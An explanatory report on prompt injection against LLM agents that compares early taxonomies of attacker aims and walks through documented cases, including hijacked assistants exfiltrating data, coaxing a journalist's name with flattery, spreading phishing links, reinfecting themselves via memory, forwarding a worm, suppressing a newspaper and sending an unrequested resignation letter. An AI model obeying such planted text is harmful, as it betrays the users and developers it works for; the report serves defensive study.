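# Attacker aims against LLM agents that early prompt injection taxonomies missed

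## How text that an AI agent reads can take control of it

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow the instructions of the text's author instead of those of the developer or user. It is called indirect when someone other than the user puts the text in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and the first classification of what an attacker could gain by it. Most of the systems at risk then did little more than answer questions. Many of their successors can send messages, install software and spend money on a user's behalf, so anyone who tests or defends them needs to know how far attackers' aims now go beyond the 2023 list.

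### One stream of text

An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, lists the usual parts: the model, its tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. Some agents also create sub-agents and give them parts of the task. An agent runs in a loop. Software sends text to the model, and the model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it outputs a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model.

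After a few rounds, the text the model reads comes from several sources. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, the output of each tool call, and any web pages, emails or support tickets the system has fetched. The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

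Older software has had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a field on a website, and a badly built site runs the command as if its own programmers had written it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the site's command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix exists for LLMs, because they have no "data" and no "instructions", only a next token to predict.

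Developers try to teach models to distinguish instructions from data. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the order of authority that several vendors document. The provider's and developer's instructions rank above the user's messages, while web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from sub-agents have no authority. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow such a ranking. Training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces it. Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

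### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread emails, and one from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. This hypothetical example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025); Atlas is the company's web browser, which has a built-in agent. The assistant has to read the stranger's email to summarise it, and if it then follows the instruction, it sends out the documents. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) identifies it as the aim of most attacks developed against ChatGPT.

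That was an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, who might tell a company's chatbot to ignore its developer and print its confidential instructions. People noticed direct injection first. According to Rijo, the security firm Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly, and a day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection".

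Damianakis and Psounis put the distinction in symbols. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the collected data (documents, web pages, tool outputs, memory and messages from sub-agents). The attacker writes a text x and gets it into u (direct injection) or into some segment of d (indirect injection). A yes-or-no test, JUDGE(R, O), checks whether the model's response R achieves the attacker's objective O against the system's rules, and the attacker looks for the x that maximizes the probability of a "yes". The definition uses a probability because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

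OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, however, uses "prompt injection" only for cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. This definition excludes direct injection.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safety training and obtain content it was trained to refuse. Injection, as Damianakis and Psounis define it, overrides the instructions of an application or a user, whatever the attacker wants done instead. The difference matters in the email example because forwarding a tax document is an ordinary act that the same user might request tomorrow. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much here, since the request is harmless in itself and the problem is that it came from the attacker instead of the user. Conversely, someone who coaxes forbidden material out of a model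 that has no developer's instructions has jailbroken it without overriding anybody. An attack can also be both, as when planted text replaces the user's task with a demand for forbidden content.

### From search chatbots to agents that act

In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues attacked real products that were modest by present standards. One was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, it could read the page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page worked even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines of a program and could pick up instructions from code the programmer had imported. For more ambitious attacks, they built their own test applications on GPT-4, at a time when the first ChatGPT plugins had only just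 appeared.

With systems like these, an attack usually caused harm only if a person trusted the output. A hijacked search chatbot could give a false summary, recommend a fraudulent site or ask for a password. Greshake and colleagues foresaw that this would change. They discussed assistants that read and send email by themselves, and warned that the risk would grow as systems ran with less oversight.

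The shift took about two years to reach a major office product. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, was disclosed in June 2025. A single crafted email could make the assistant leak data without a click from the user. Rijo gives the flaw's official severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Damianakis and Psounis also list a working attack from the same year that ran an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

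Agents have since gained much wider powers. The one in Atlas views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, so a successful attacker could in principle do most of what the user can do there, such as forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud. Rijo reports that Google shipped an agent in July 2026 that books travel and fills in forms without supervision. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports the view of Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

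OpenAI trained an LLM to attack its Atlas agent by trial and error, letting it test each draft attack on a simulation of the agent before settling on a final version. In one attack, the model placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. This happened in OpenAI's own tests, and the company used the finding to strengthen Atlas, so it is evidence of what an agent could be made to do, but not of what criminals were doing.

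Agents can also gain new abilities after release. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for two-way connections between AI systems and data sources. The model learns what each tool does from a written description, so the server's operator also contributes text that the model reads. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders that an agent can find and load as a task requires, and the format has been an open standard since December 2025. The old advice to treat outside text as mere data doesn't work for skills, because users install them so that the agent will follow the instructions.

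Agents now also interact with one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents rely on its output. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's privileges, and can therefore alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Agents already have the abilities this scenario requires.

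Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The rate in the scan is low, but an average over the whole web probably understates the danger to any one agent, because attackers choose where to place their instructions and can email them directly to the target.

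### Why testers need a list of aims

The test for success in the formula above refers to an objective O, which someone has to specify before testing starts. An evaluation that checks only for leaked data will pass an agent that leaks nothing but resigns on its user's behalf. David C therefore advises designers to understand what goals an attacker might have, and to log enough of the system's activity to recognise an attempted attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using up-to-date lists of risks to plan for threats. They name those from OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

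Defences also depend on the attacker's aim. OpenAI analyses an attack as the combination of a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. One of its safeguards, Safe Url, detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. This is a sensible defence against exfiltration, but it would not stop an attacker who wants the agent to give its own user a slanted summary, because that attack sends no information to a third party.

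Running more tests does not make up for leaving out one of an attacker's aims. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, far too many for anyone to search. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that the many attacks a red team (testers who play the attacker) finds may all be versions of the same one. Damianakis and Psounis found something similar when they merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled thousands of them. The attacks mostly combined techniques from a few families, and widely used agent benchmarks covered only part of the range.

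Their own map, however, sorts attacks by how the text works on the model, and they deliberately leave out what the attacker wants. It classes poisoned tool servers and injection between agents as new channels for familiar techniques. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the people who use those channels want anything new, because an attacker's aim is separate from the route the text takes and from the attacker's position in the task.

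### A problem to contain

As of late 2026, few specialists expect a complete fix for prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that it is "not solvable, only containable". OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Two weeks earlier, David C wrote on the NCSC's blog that it may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be, and that LLMs may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

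OpenAI and David C agree on the forecast but give different reasons for it. OpenAI treats injection as a form of social engineering, like the tricks fraudsters use to get employees to break rules, and a better model should fall for it less often. The company expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist it better than a human employee. It says most of the attacks it knows of already fail because the agent refuses, although one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that looked like routine staff business, worked in half of the trials. David C attributes the problem to the architecture and calls LLMs "inherently confusable", which suggests that better training will lower the failure rate but never bring it to zero. Both explanations could be true on the present evidence. Even a low failure rate matters for an agent with access to a bank account, because an attacker can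 keep trying.

In practice, both views lead to much the same advice, which is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, an assistant would lose access to the user's files while reading a stranger's email. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports interim advice that the NCSC published in August after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI models. The agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, it recommended running agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, with network connections blocked by default where possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, had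 gone further in May and advised using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with products sold on their ability to work inside the user's own accounts.

Containment can also fail. Willison identified three conditions that together make an agent critically exploitable: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's "rule of two" would allow an agent at most two of them in any session without human approval. Fogel considers both ideas helpful, but points to research in which attacks succeeded with only two of the conditions present. He said lists of pre-approved commands have also backfired, because in some attacks the list already included the commands the hijacked agent needed.

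## What the early classifications listed

The 2023 classification by Greshake and colleagues has six entries: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. The researchers adapted existing classifications of cyber threats and worked out how instructions hidden in retrieved text could bring each threat about. Because models were flexible and companies were connecting them to more and more software, the researchers expected most of the old threats to carry over, and thought it conceivable that every known cybersecurity threat could be mapped onto LLM applications.

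The researchers sorted attacks by threat rather than technique so that the list would still apply after models and techniques changed. For example, an update might block one way of disguising an instruction, but attackers would still want passwords. The researchers therefore described delivery separately. Text could reach a model through a page it retrieves, an email, an image, or a passage that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into the chat. They did the same for victims, who could be the public at large, a chosen person, an automated system such as a spam filter, or the company running the model.

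Because of this separation, a new channel does not by itself require a seventh entry. But the six entries differ in kind. Fraud is a criminal's goal, while intrusion and malware are mostly ways of gaining or extending control, and do not specify what the attacker does with it. A list derived from cyber threats is also built around an attacker and a victim, so it has no obvious place for someone who plants instructions without meaning harm.

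### The test systems

Greshake and colleagues built a test application whose tools let the model search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look up contacts in an address book, and store notes in a simple memory. All of these tools were mock-ups that returned prepared content, so the model could not reach a real website or mailbox. The researchers designed the application before Bing Chat and the ChatGPT plugins came out, guessing what future products might look like, and later found that their guess was close.

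The mock tools let the researchers show a model leaking a user's data or emailing the user's contacts, but not spending the user's money, because none of the tools could make payments.

They also attacked two commercial products, Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they wrote instructions into web pages stored on their own computers and opened the pages in the Edge browser, which let them test the real chatbot without putting the instructions on the public web. They did not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins because they had no access to them.

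The researchers did not measure success rates. They explained that a rate is hard to define for a conversation because the outcome depends on what the user asks first, how convincing the model is, and whether it keeps up the manipulation through later questions. They reported that the attacks were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how easy the writing was. Their demonstrations are good evidence that each outcome was possible on a particular system in 2023, but not of how often an attacker would have succeeded.

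### Theft and fraud

Information gathering means stealing users' data, such as passwords, personal details or the contents of a chat. An attacker can use a hijacked model to coax the data out of the user. If the model can read and send email, the attacker may be able to take the data without involving a person. To demonstrate this, the researchers imagined a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers. They planted an instruction to find out the user's real name and tested it on the mock application and on Bing Chat.

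In one Bing Chat session, the planted text told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but didn't suggest any topics or methods. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real one. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, whose address contained a code based on the name. The model came up with the small talk and flattery itself. Greshake and colleagues concluded that an attacker might only need to state a goal.

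Their second category, fraud, covers cases where the model spreads a scam, for instance by sending people to a phishing site (a fake site that collects passwords). The researchers worried that people who had learned to distrust phishing emails would still trust a search engine. In their test, Bing Chat told the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. It also added a time limit that nobody had asked for. As in the rest of this category, the attacker profits only if the person falls for the scam, because the model has no access to an account.

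### Control and contagion

Intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to the victim's model or to the systems behind it. The researchers demonstrated remote control on the mock application. A model they had already compromised fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server, then answered the user in the voice of a pirate, a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker might order.

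Another demonstration used the application's memory to make an intrusion outlast a conversation. The injected text made the model save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until it read its notes from the last conversation at the user's request and was reinfected.

The attack on GitHub Copilot belongs to the same category. The researchers put instructions in a comment inside a software package, and these influenced Copilot's output when the programmer had the package open. This was their weakest result, which depended heavily on the surrounding code and shrank considerably in larger programs. The instructions were still hard to catch, since automated tests ignore comments and only a person reading the code would notice them.

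Greshake and colleagues used malware, their fourth category, to mean two rather different things. One is an ordinary malicious program that the model persuades people to download. In one version, Bing Chat presented a harmful link as an urgent browser update, a pretext it generated on its own. In another, it included the link in an answer as suggested further reading. The researchers considered the second version more dangerous because Bing Chat's normal answers contained similar links.

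The other kind of malware is the injected text itself, which can spread from one system to the next like a computer worm. In the mock application, an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the injection to them. Any assistant that read those emails could then do the same. The researchers pointed out that a worm could also spread through a memory shared by several applications. The 2023 list therefore included one AI system passing an attack to another, although the demonstration used separate email assistants that shared no task.

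### Altered and missing answers

In the attacks described so far, the model does something harmful in addition to its task. Manipulated content covers attacks on the task itself, such as a false summary, a slanted search result or an omitted source. Greshake and colleagues tested these only on Bing Chat, because the mock application had no real search results to distort.

Some of the injections were instructions to give wrong answers, without specifying which. Others specified a particular falsehood, and one got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. To test political slant, the researchers gave the model a description of a conservative or a liberal person and told it to agree with that person. The description named no issues, but the answers were often biased in the expected direction across topics.

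The strangest behaviour came from the attempt to block a source, in which the researchers instructed Bing Chat not to use The New York Times. When they asked for the day's headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper itself, Bing Chat accused The New York Times of spreading misinformation. Asked for evidence, it searched the web for support for the injected instruction and misread what it found. In one session, it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which has nothing to do with accuracy. Greshake and colleagues also listed automated defamation here, but gave no example because the subject was too sensitive.

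Availability, the last category, covers attacks that make a system slow, useless or unreachable. One injection gave Bing Chat so much hidden work to do before answering that it often timed out. Another made it return links with no text. A third told it not to search the web, which often worked. These attacks can harm the company as well as the user, since the company pays for the wasted computation.

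Another attack in this group made Bing Chat garble its own search queries. The results were then irrelevant, and the chatbot sometimes invented an answer and cited them anyway. A made-up answer with false citations looks like manipulated content, but the researchers filed the attack under availability because the attacker only wanted to break the search function and the false answer was a by-product. They classified this borderline case by the attacker's intention, even though the user would have seen much the same thing if the attacker had intended to manipulate the content.

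### Mentioned but not classified

Greshake and colleagues also touched on several matters that have become more prominent since, without giving any of them a category.

The researchers described undisclosed advertising as a form of search engine optimisation, the practice of tailoring a web page so that it ranks higher in search results, and demonstrated it on Bing Chat. A seller plants text that makes the chatbot promote a product without revealing that the recommendation is an advertisement. Microsoft was already exploring paid advertisements in the chat, and the researchers thought injected ones could be worse, since they are completely undisclosed and may be more dishonest. They classed this as manipulated content, which makes sense from the user's point of view, because the user gets a slanted answer. But the category then includes both a shop praising its own goods and a government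 suppressing a newspaper. The shop owns the page the model is reading and wants that page to do well, whereas the government is interfering with what other people have written.

In discussing their study's limits, they mentioned anecdotal reports of people putting instructions for Bing Chat or GPT-4 on their personal web pages. They cited the reports as a sign that injections would work outside the laboratory, but did not discuss what these people wanted. These people were writing on their own sites and may have meant no harm.

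The attack on code completion includes doctored documentation. An attacker changes the public documentation of a popular software project, a developer downloads it, and the assistant's suggestions change. The researchers suggested that even a subtle change, such as a few extra examples of bad code, might be enough to make the assistant introduce security flaws. This resembles a later concern about tool servers, because in both cases the supplier of a software component also supplies text that the model reads.

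The early classifications mention money only as a motive. An attacker might steal data through an email assistant for financial gain or for surveillance. The classifications do not discuss an attacker who has the assistant make a payment.

They left autonomous agents to future research. Their open questions included whether injections could spread from agent to agent, whether an agent could preserve an injection by planning and reflecting on its own output, and whether an attacker could deceive a model that supervises other models. They had demonstrated the email worm, but they did not work out what an attacker would want from a group of agents that cooperate on a task.

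### A prediction that held up

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, closely matches the 2023 list. Damianakis and Psounis count it among the working exploits that vendors have confirmed, and it is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Greshake and colleagues had described almost the same attack under information gathering, including the absence of a human in the loop. They had also named Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products they would have liked to test.

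The attack fit an existing category, even though it came more than two years later and targeted a product the researchers had never worked with. They had hoped for this kind of result when they chose to sort by threat. The prediction was perhaps a safe one, since an email assistant with access to private files was an obvious target.

### Lists that began with the person typing

Several other early lists dealt with direct injection, where the attacker is the user. In November 2022, before indirect injection had a name, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) divided attacks on GPT-3 into two types. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen text instead of doing its task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes the model reveal the developer's instructions. These may be a trade secret, and knowing them can help an attacker plan further attacks.

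Perez and Ribeiro measured how often simple handwritten attacks worked on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website, such as a grammar corrector. Their best goal-hijacking attack worked 58.6 per cent of the time and their best prompt-leaking attack 23.6 per cent. The most capable model they tested was the easiest to hijack, while the smallest was hijacked in 13.8 per cent of attempts. Hijacking succeeded more often, at 70 per cent, when the attacker's chosen text was harmless.

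These numbers were possible because the outcome was simply whether the model printed the text. Because goal hijacking is defined by that outcome, it doesn't capture why anyone would want the text printed. A fake job recommendation and a fraudulent payment request would both count as goal hijacking, so the category is too broad to show that an aim is missing.

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried the known attacks on ten commercial applications and had only partial success, with two of the ten. Many of the applications treated user input as material to analyse, not as a request to answer. The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that adapts its attack to how an application behaves. It succeeded against 31 of 36 applications. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, a note-taking service with more than 20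 million users.

Liu, Deng and colleagues tested for five outcomes, which they called prompt leaking, code generation, content manipulation, spam generation and information gathering. Some of the names overlap with the 2023 classification, but their attacker types into the application directly, and they expressly excluded attacks through poisoned outside sources. In the information-gathering test, for instance, they asked the application to write something that would persuade users to give their ages. Only the attacker read the reply, so the test shows what text an attacker could get out of the application but doesn't show anyone giving up data.

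Their two case studies describe aims that a real attacker might well have. In one, they extracted the instructions behind Writesonic, a writing assistant. The instructions were to stay positive about the company and to recommend its products in any comparison with competitors. They then used these instructions to build a copy of the service, and its answers were strikingly similar to the original's. In the other, they got a free service called Parea to do unrelated programming work. The developer pays for every token, and they estimated that this abuse would cost $259.20 a day at 90,000 tokens a minute and $0.002 per thousand tokens.

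The six threats do not include separate entries for stealing instructions or using a model at someone else's expense. Wasted computation is listed under availability, but as a way to disrupt a service, whereas someone using a model for free wants the service to keep running. The two aims probably lack their own entries because Greshake and colleagues mainly asked what a stranger could do to a user. In both cases, the user is the attacker and the developer bears the loss.

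### A definition without a list

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, took another approach and defined injection so generally that they needed no list of aims. An application has a target task, which consists of an instruction sᵗ and some data xᵗ. Normally it sends the model the two joined together, sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ. The attacker cannot change the instruction but can change the data, and has an injected task in mind with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. The attacker replaces the original data with

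x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ),

where A stands for any method of combining the three. The model then receives sᵗ ⊕ x̃, and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected task instead of the target task. Different attacks are simply different choices of A.

Liu, Jia and colleagues used the definition to compare five attacks and ten defences across ten models and seven tasks, and found none of the defences sufficient. The definition allows any injected task, so in principle it covers every attacker aim, but it does not classify those aims. The researchers distinguish only between an attacker who wants a small change in the correct answer and one who wants something unrelated.

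In the main example, an employer asks a model whether a job applicant has at least three years' experience with a certain programming tool, and the applicant adds text to their résumé to make the model answer "yes". In another, someone posts spam on social media and wants the filter to pass it. Both attackers want a favourable verdict on something they submitted themselves. The definition doesn't distinguish them from other attackers, because its formula has no term for the author's relation to the text.

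### Résumés and purchases in the OWASP list

OWASP (2023) published a draft of the industry's main list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, on 1 July 2023, about a month after the group that wrote it was formed. Version 1.1 followed in October. By then the group had collected 43 proposed threats and voted to narrow them to ten. The list is organised by weakness, and attackers' aims appear only in the examples. Its entries include prompt injection, supply chain vulnerabilities and excessive agency, which means giving a model more powers or independence than it needs.

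Those examples already include two aims that have no category in the 2023 classification. In one scenario from the July draft, a job applicant uploads a résumé containing an injection, and the model tells the employer that the person is a good candidate whatever the résumé says. In another, a user has connected an assistant to an online shop, and an instruction on an unrelated website makes it buy things without permission. OWASP kept both scenarios in the October version. The reference list for the injection entry also links to a résumé demonstration that Kai Greshake, first author on the 2023 classification, had put online.

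An aim missing from one list could therefore still appear elsewhere in the field. Doctored résumés and unauthorised purchases were both in a widely read industry document within months of the first classification, so people had foreseen them. However, each example is a hypothetical case of a sentence or two, with no test or incident behind it, and the shopping example doesn't explain how the attacker benefits from the purchase.

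OWASP also listed malicious plugins, but it filed them under the supply chain, alongside tampered models and compromised software packages, rather than under prompt injection. In the July draft, an attacker uses a malicious or vulnerable ChatGPT plugin to steal data, run code or produce harmful content. In the October version, an attacker offers a flight-search plugin that generates fake links and leads users into scams. OWASP did not describe a tool whose written description manipulates the model.

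Some of the other scenarios go beyond theft. An injected instruction makes the model delete the user's emails, send spam from their mailbox, or transfer ownership of their code repositories and lock them out. OWASP recommended that applications ask for the user's approval before privileged operations such as sending or deleting email, and the same precaution would help with purchases.

The OWASP list has less on agents that manipulate one another. In the nearest example, two models share a plugin, and one model has higher privileges. The ordinary model passes its output to the plugin unchecked, which causes the plugin to shut down. The missing check is at fault, and nobody deceives the privileged model. The list also has no example of a website owner using injected text to keep automated readers away.

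### The lists side by side

Two more classifications followed in early 2024. In *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) offered a set of categories as a checklist for developers. They described a cat-and-mouse game between developers and users who misuse the models, so they again started from the person typing. Damianakis and Psounis place this paper, along with Perez and Ribeiro's work and HouYi, among the early efforts that recorded observed tricks or derived only a few categories before agents became common.

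The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, in January 2024. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the schemes from NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS divide the subject by different criteria and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Comparing the lists by their headings is therefore risky. OWASP has no heading for job applicants or purchases, so a reader who checked only its ten titles would miss both.

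The early lists may not cover five developments since then. Website owners plant instructions to keep automated readers away from their content, and authors plant them to win a favourable judgement from an AI reviewer. Attackers poison the tools that agents connect to, target agents that can spend money, or use one agent to manipulate another. The table shows which of these the early lists named or illustrated with an example. It does not count definitions broad enough to cover any outcome.

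| List | Owners against automated readers | Authors seeking a favourable judgement | Poisoned tools | Payments by agents | Agents manipulating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro | None | None | None | None | None |
| Greshake and colleagues | Instructions on personal pages, purpose not discussed | Undisclosed advertising, under manipulated content | Doctored code documentation, under intrusion | None; financial gain only as a motive | Worm between email assistants, under malware; cooperating agents left to future research |
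| Liu, Deng and colleagues | None | None | None | None | None |
| Liu, Jia and colleagues | None | Doctored résumé; spam meant to pass a filter | None | None | None |
| OWASP | None | Doctored résumé | Malicious plugins, under supply chain | Unauthorised purchases through a shopping plugin | None |

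## How to tell a missing aim from a new route

When an early taxonomy omits an attack, the attackers may have a new aim, or they may be pursuing an old one through software that did not exist in 2023. Describing each attack by its aim, its route and the attacker's position helps to tell these cases apart.

The injector is whoever places the instructions, whether or not they mean harm. The aim is the outcome the injector wants, described without reference to how the text reaches the model. The route is the channel that carries the text to the model, such as a web page, a document, a tool description or another agent's message. The position is the injector's relation to the task. An injector is a participant if the task needs their content, as with a job applicant whose résumé an agent is assessing, and a bystander if the agent comes across their content while doing the task but doesn't need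 it.

### One password, two routes

Suppose an attacker wants a user's password, which is stored in a file the agent can read. The attacker could plant instructions on a web page and wait for the user to ask the agent to summarize it, or run a tool server and put the instructions in a tool's description. Either way, the agent opens the file and sends out the password. Greshake and colleagues listed this aim under information gathering before MCP servers existed.

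The route still matters to a defender because a filter that scans downloaded web pages will not check a tool description, and an application may give the description more weight than the page. Damianakis and Psounis compiled an order of authority from vendors' documents, in which a developer's own tool definitions rank high and descriptions from MCP servers have no authority. An application that treats the two alike gives the attacker's text more authority than it should have. The attacker's position may also change, since whoever wrote the page could have no part in the task, while the server's operator supplies a tool that the task needs.

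One route can also serve several aims, so the revised edition of NIST's taxonomy (2025) lists some attacks more than once.

A quick check is to complete the sentence "The injector wants..." without mentioning a channel. "The user's password" works, but "to poison a tool server" doesn't, because people do that to get something else. Of the five later developments, only keeping automated readers away and winning a favourable judgement are aims. A poisoned tool is a route, spending money is an ability of the agent, and "agents manipulating agents" only describes who passes the text on. Someone might poison a tool to get a password or to get something nobody listed in 2023.

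Deciding how finely to divide aims is harder. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in classifying attacks by nine properties, such as whether the system trusts the source and whether the user can see the text. It keeps a property only if no other property fully expresses it and if changing it affects what a defence must do, such as what it has to observe or where it has to intervene. The condition about defences is useful for aims as well, but for an aim to be new, the outcome has to differ too. The two password thefts need different defences but have the same aim.

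### Absent, uncategorised or misfiled

An aim can be missing from a list in three degrees. It is absent if the text never mentions it. It is uncategorised if the text mentions it but gives it no category, as with the aim of people who put instructions for chatbots on their own web pages in 2023. It is misfiled if the only category that covers it is wrong about, for example, who is acting, who gets hurt or what would count as success. Undisclosed advertising, which the 2023 list files with political censorship under manipulated content, may be misfiled.

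Each grade applies to only one list. Doctored résumés have no category in the 2023 classification, but they appear in OWASP's examples from the same year. A grade depends on what the list's definitions cover, not on which attacks its authors tried. Greshake and colleagues called their demonstrations "intrinsically not exhaustive", so an outcome they never demonstrated could still belong to one of their categories.

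People will disagree most about what is misfiled, because almost any category can be read broadly enough to cover cases it wasn't meant for. There has to be some limit on how broadly categories are read.

### The checklist test

To separate missing aims from new routes, this report applies its own practical test of whether someone using the 2023 list as a checklist would have looked for the attack. Security teams do use lists this way. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes them using OWASP's list as a coverage checklist when they work out threats and plan attacks on their own systems.

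A hypothetical tester has the six definitions from 2023 and a full description of a present-day agent, including its tools and the accounts it can use, but has heard of no incident since 2023. For each definition, the tester asks what that threat would mean for this agent and writes a test for it. The tester is given the agent's description because otherwise every new product would seem to bring a new aim. The tester must also be able to point to the words in the definitions that prompted each test, so that a very imaginative tester can't make up for poor definitions.

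By this standard, password theft was on the checklist, whatever route the attacker used. The entry on information gathering includes credentials, so the tester would put a dummy password in the agent's files and check whether it leaked. The tester might never think of planting the instructions in a tool description. That would be a real gap in the evaluation, but it would be a missing route rather than a missing aim.

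The resignation letter that OpenAI's simulated attacker got the Atlas agent to send is a less clear case. Greshake and colleagues list making calls to other software under intrusion, and sending an email is such a call. But their entry is about gaining access. A tester working from it would probably check whether an outsider could take control of the agent, and would have no particular reason to check whether the agent might resign from its user's job. The aim looks misfiled, though someone who reads "intrusion" broadly could reasonably disagree.

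### The case that nothing is missing

Security specialists traditionally sort harm to information into loss of confidentiality (private information is exposed), loss of integrity (someone improperly changes information) and loss of availability (people can't use information when they need it). *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) sorts a large collection of documented prompt injections this way, most of them Rehberger's own findings in products from companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. One argument is that if these three categories cover every attack, no aim can be missing.

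The premise is close to true, but only because the categories are very loose. Under confidentiality, Rehberger included a web page that got Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer, to download and run malware. The malware added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which goes well beyond a loss of privacy. He filed scams under integrity, including a Google document whose hidden text made the built-in AI tell the reader to call a phone number. Data leaks appear under both headings, because he filed one under integrity that works through the text display of a command-line program. He also noted that some people consider the three categories incomplete.

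NIST defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system to perform badly at its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Nearly every successful prompt injection does that, so classifying one as an integrity violation tells us little about it. NIST has also used more than three categories. GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* describes an additional one, abuse, in which an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to repurpose a system. NIST's 2025 edition instead has misuse enablement, which covers getting around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use.

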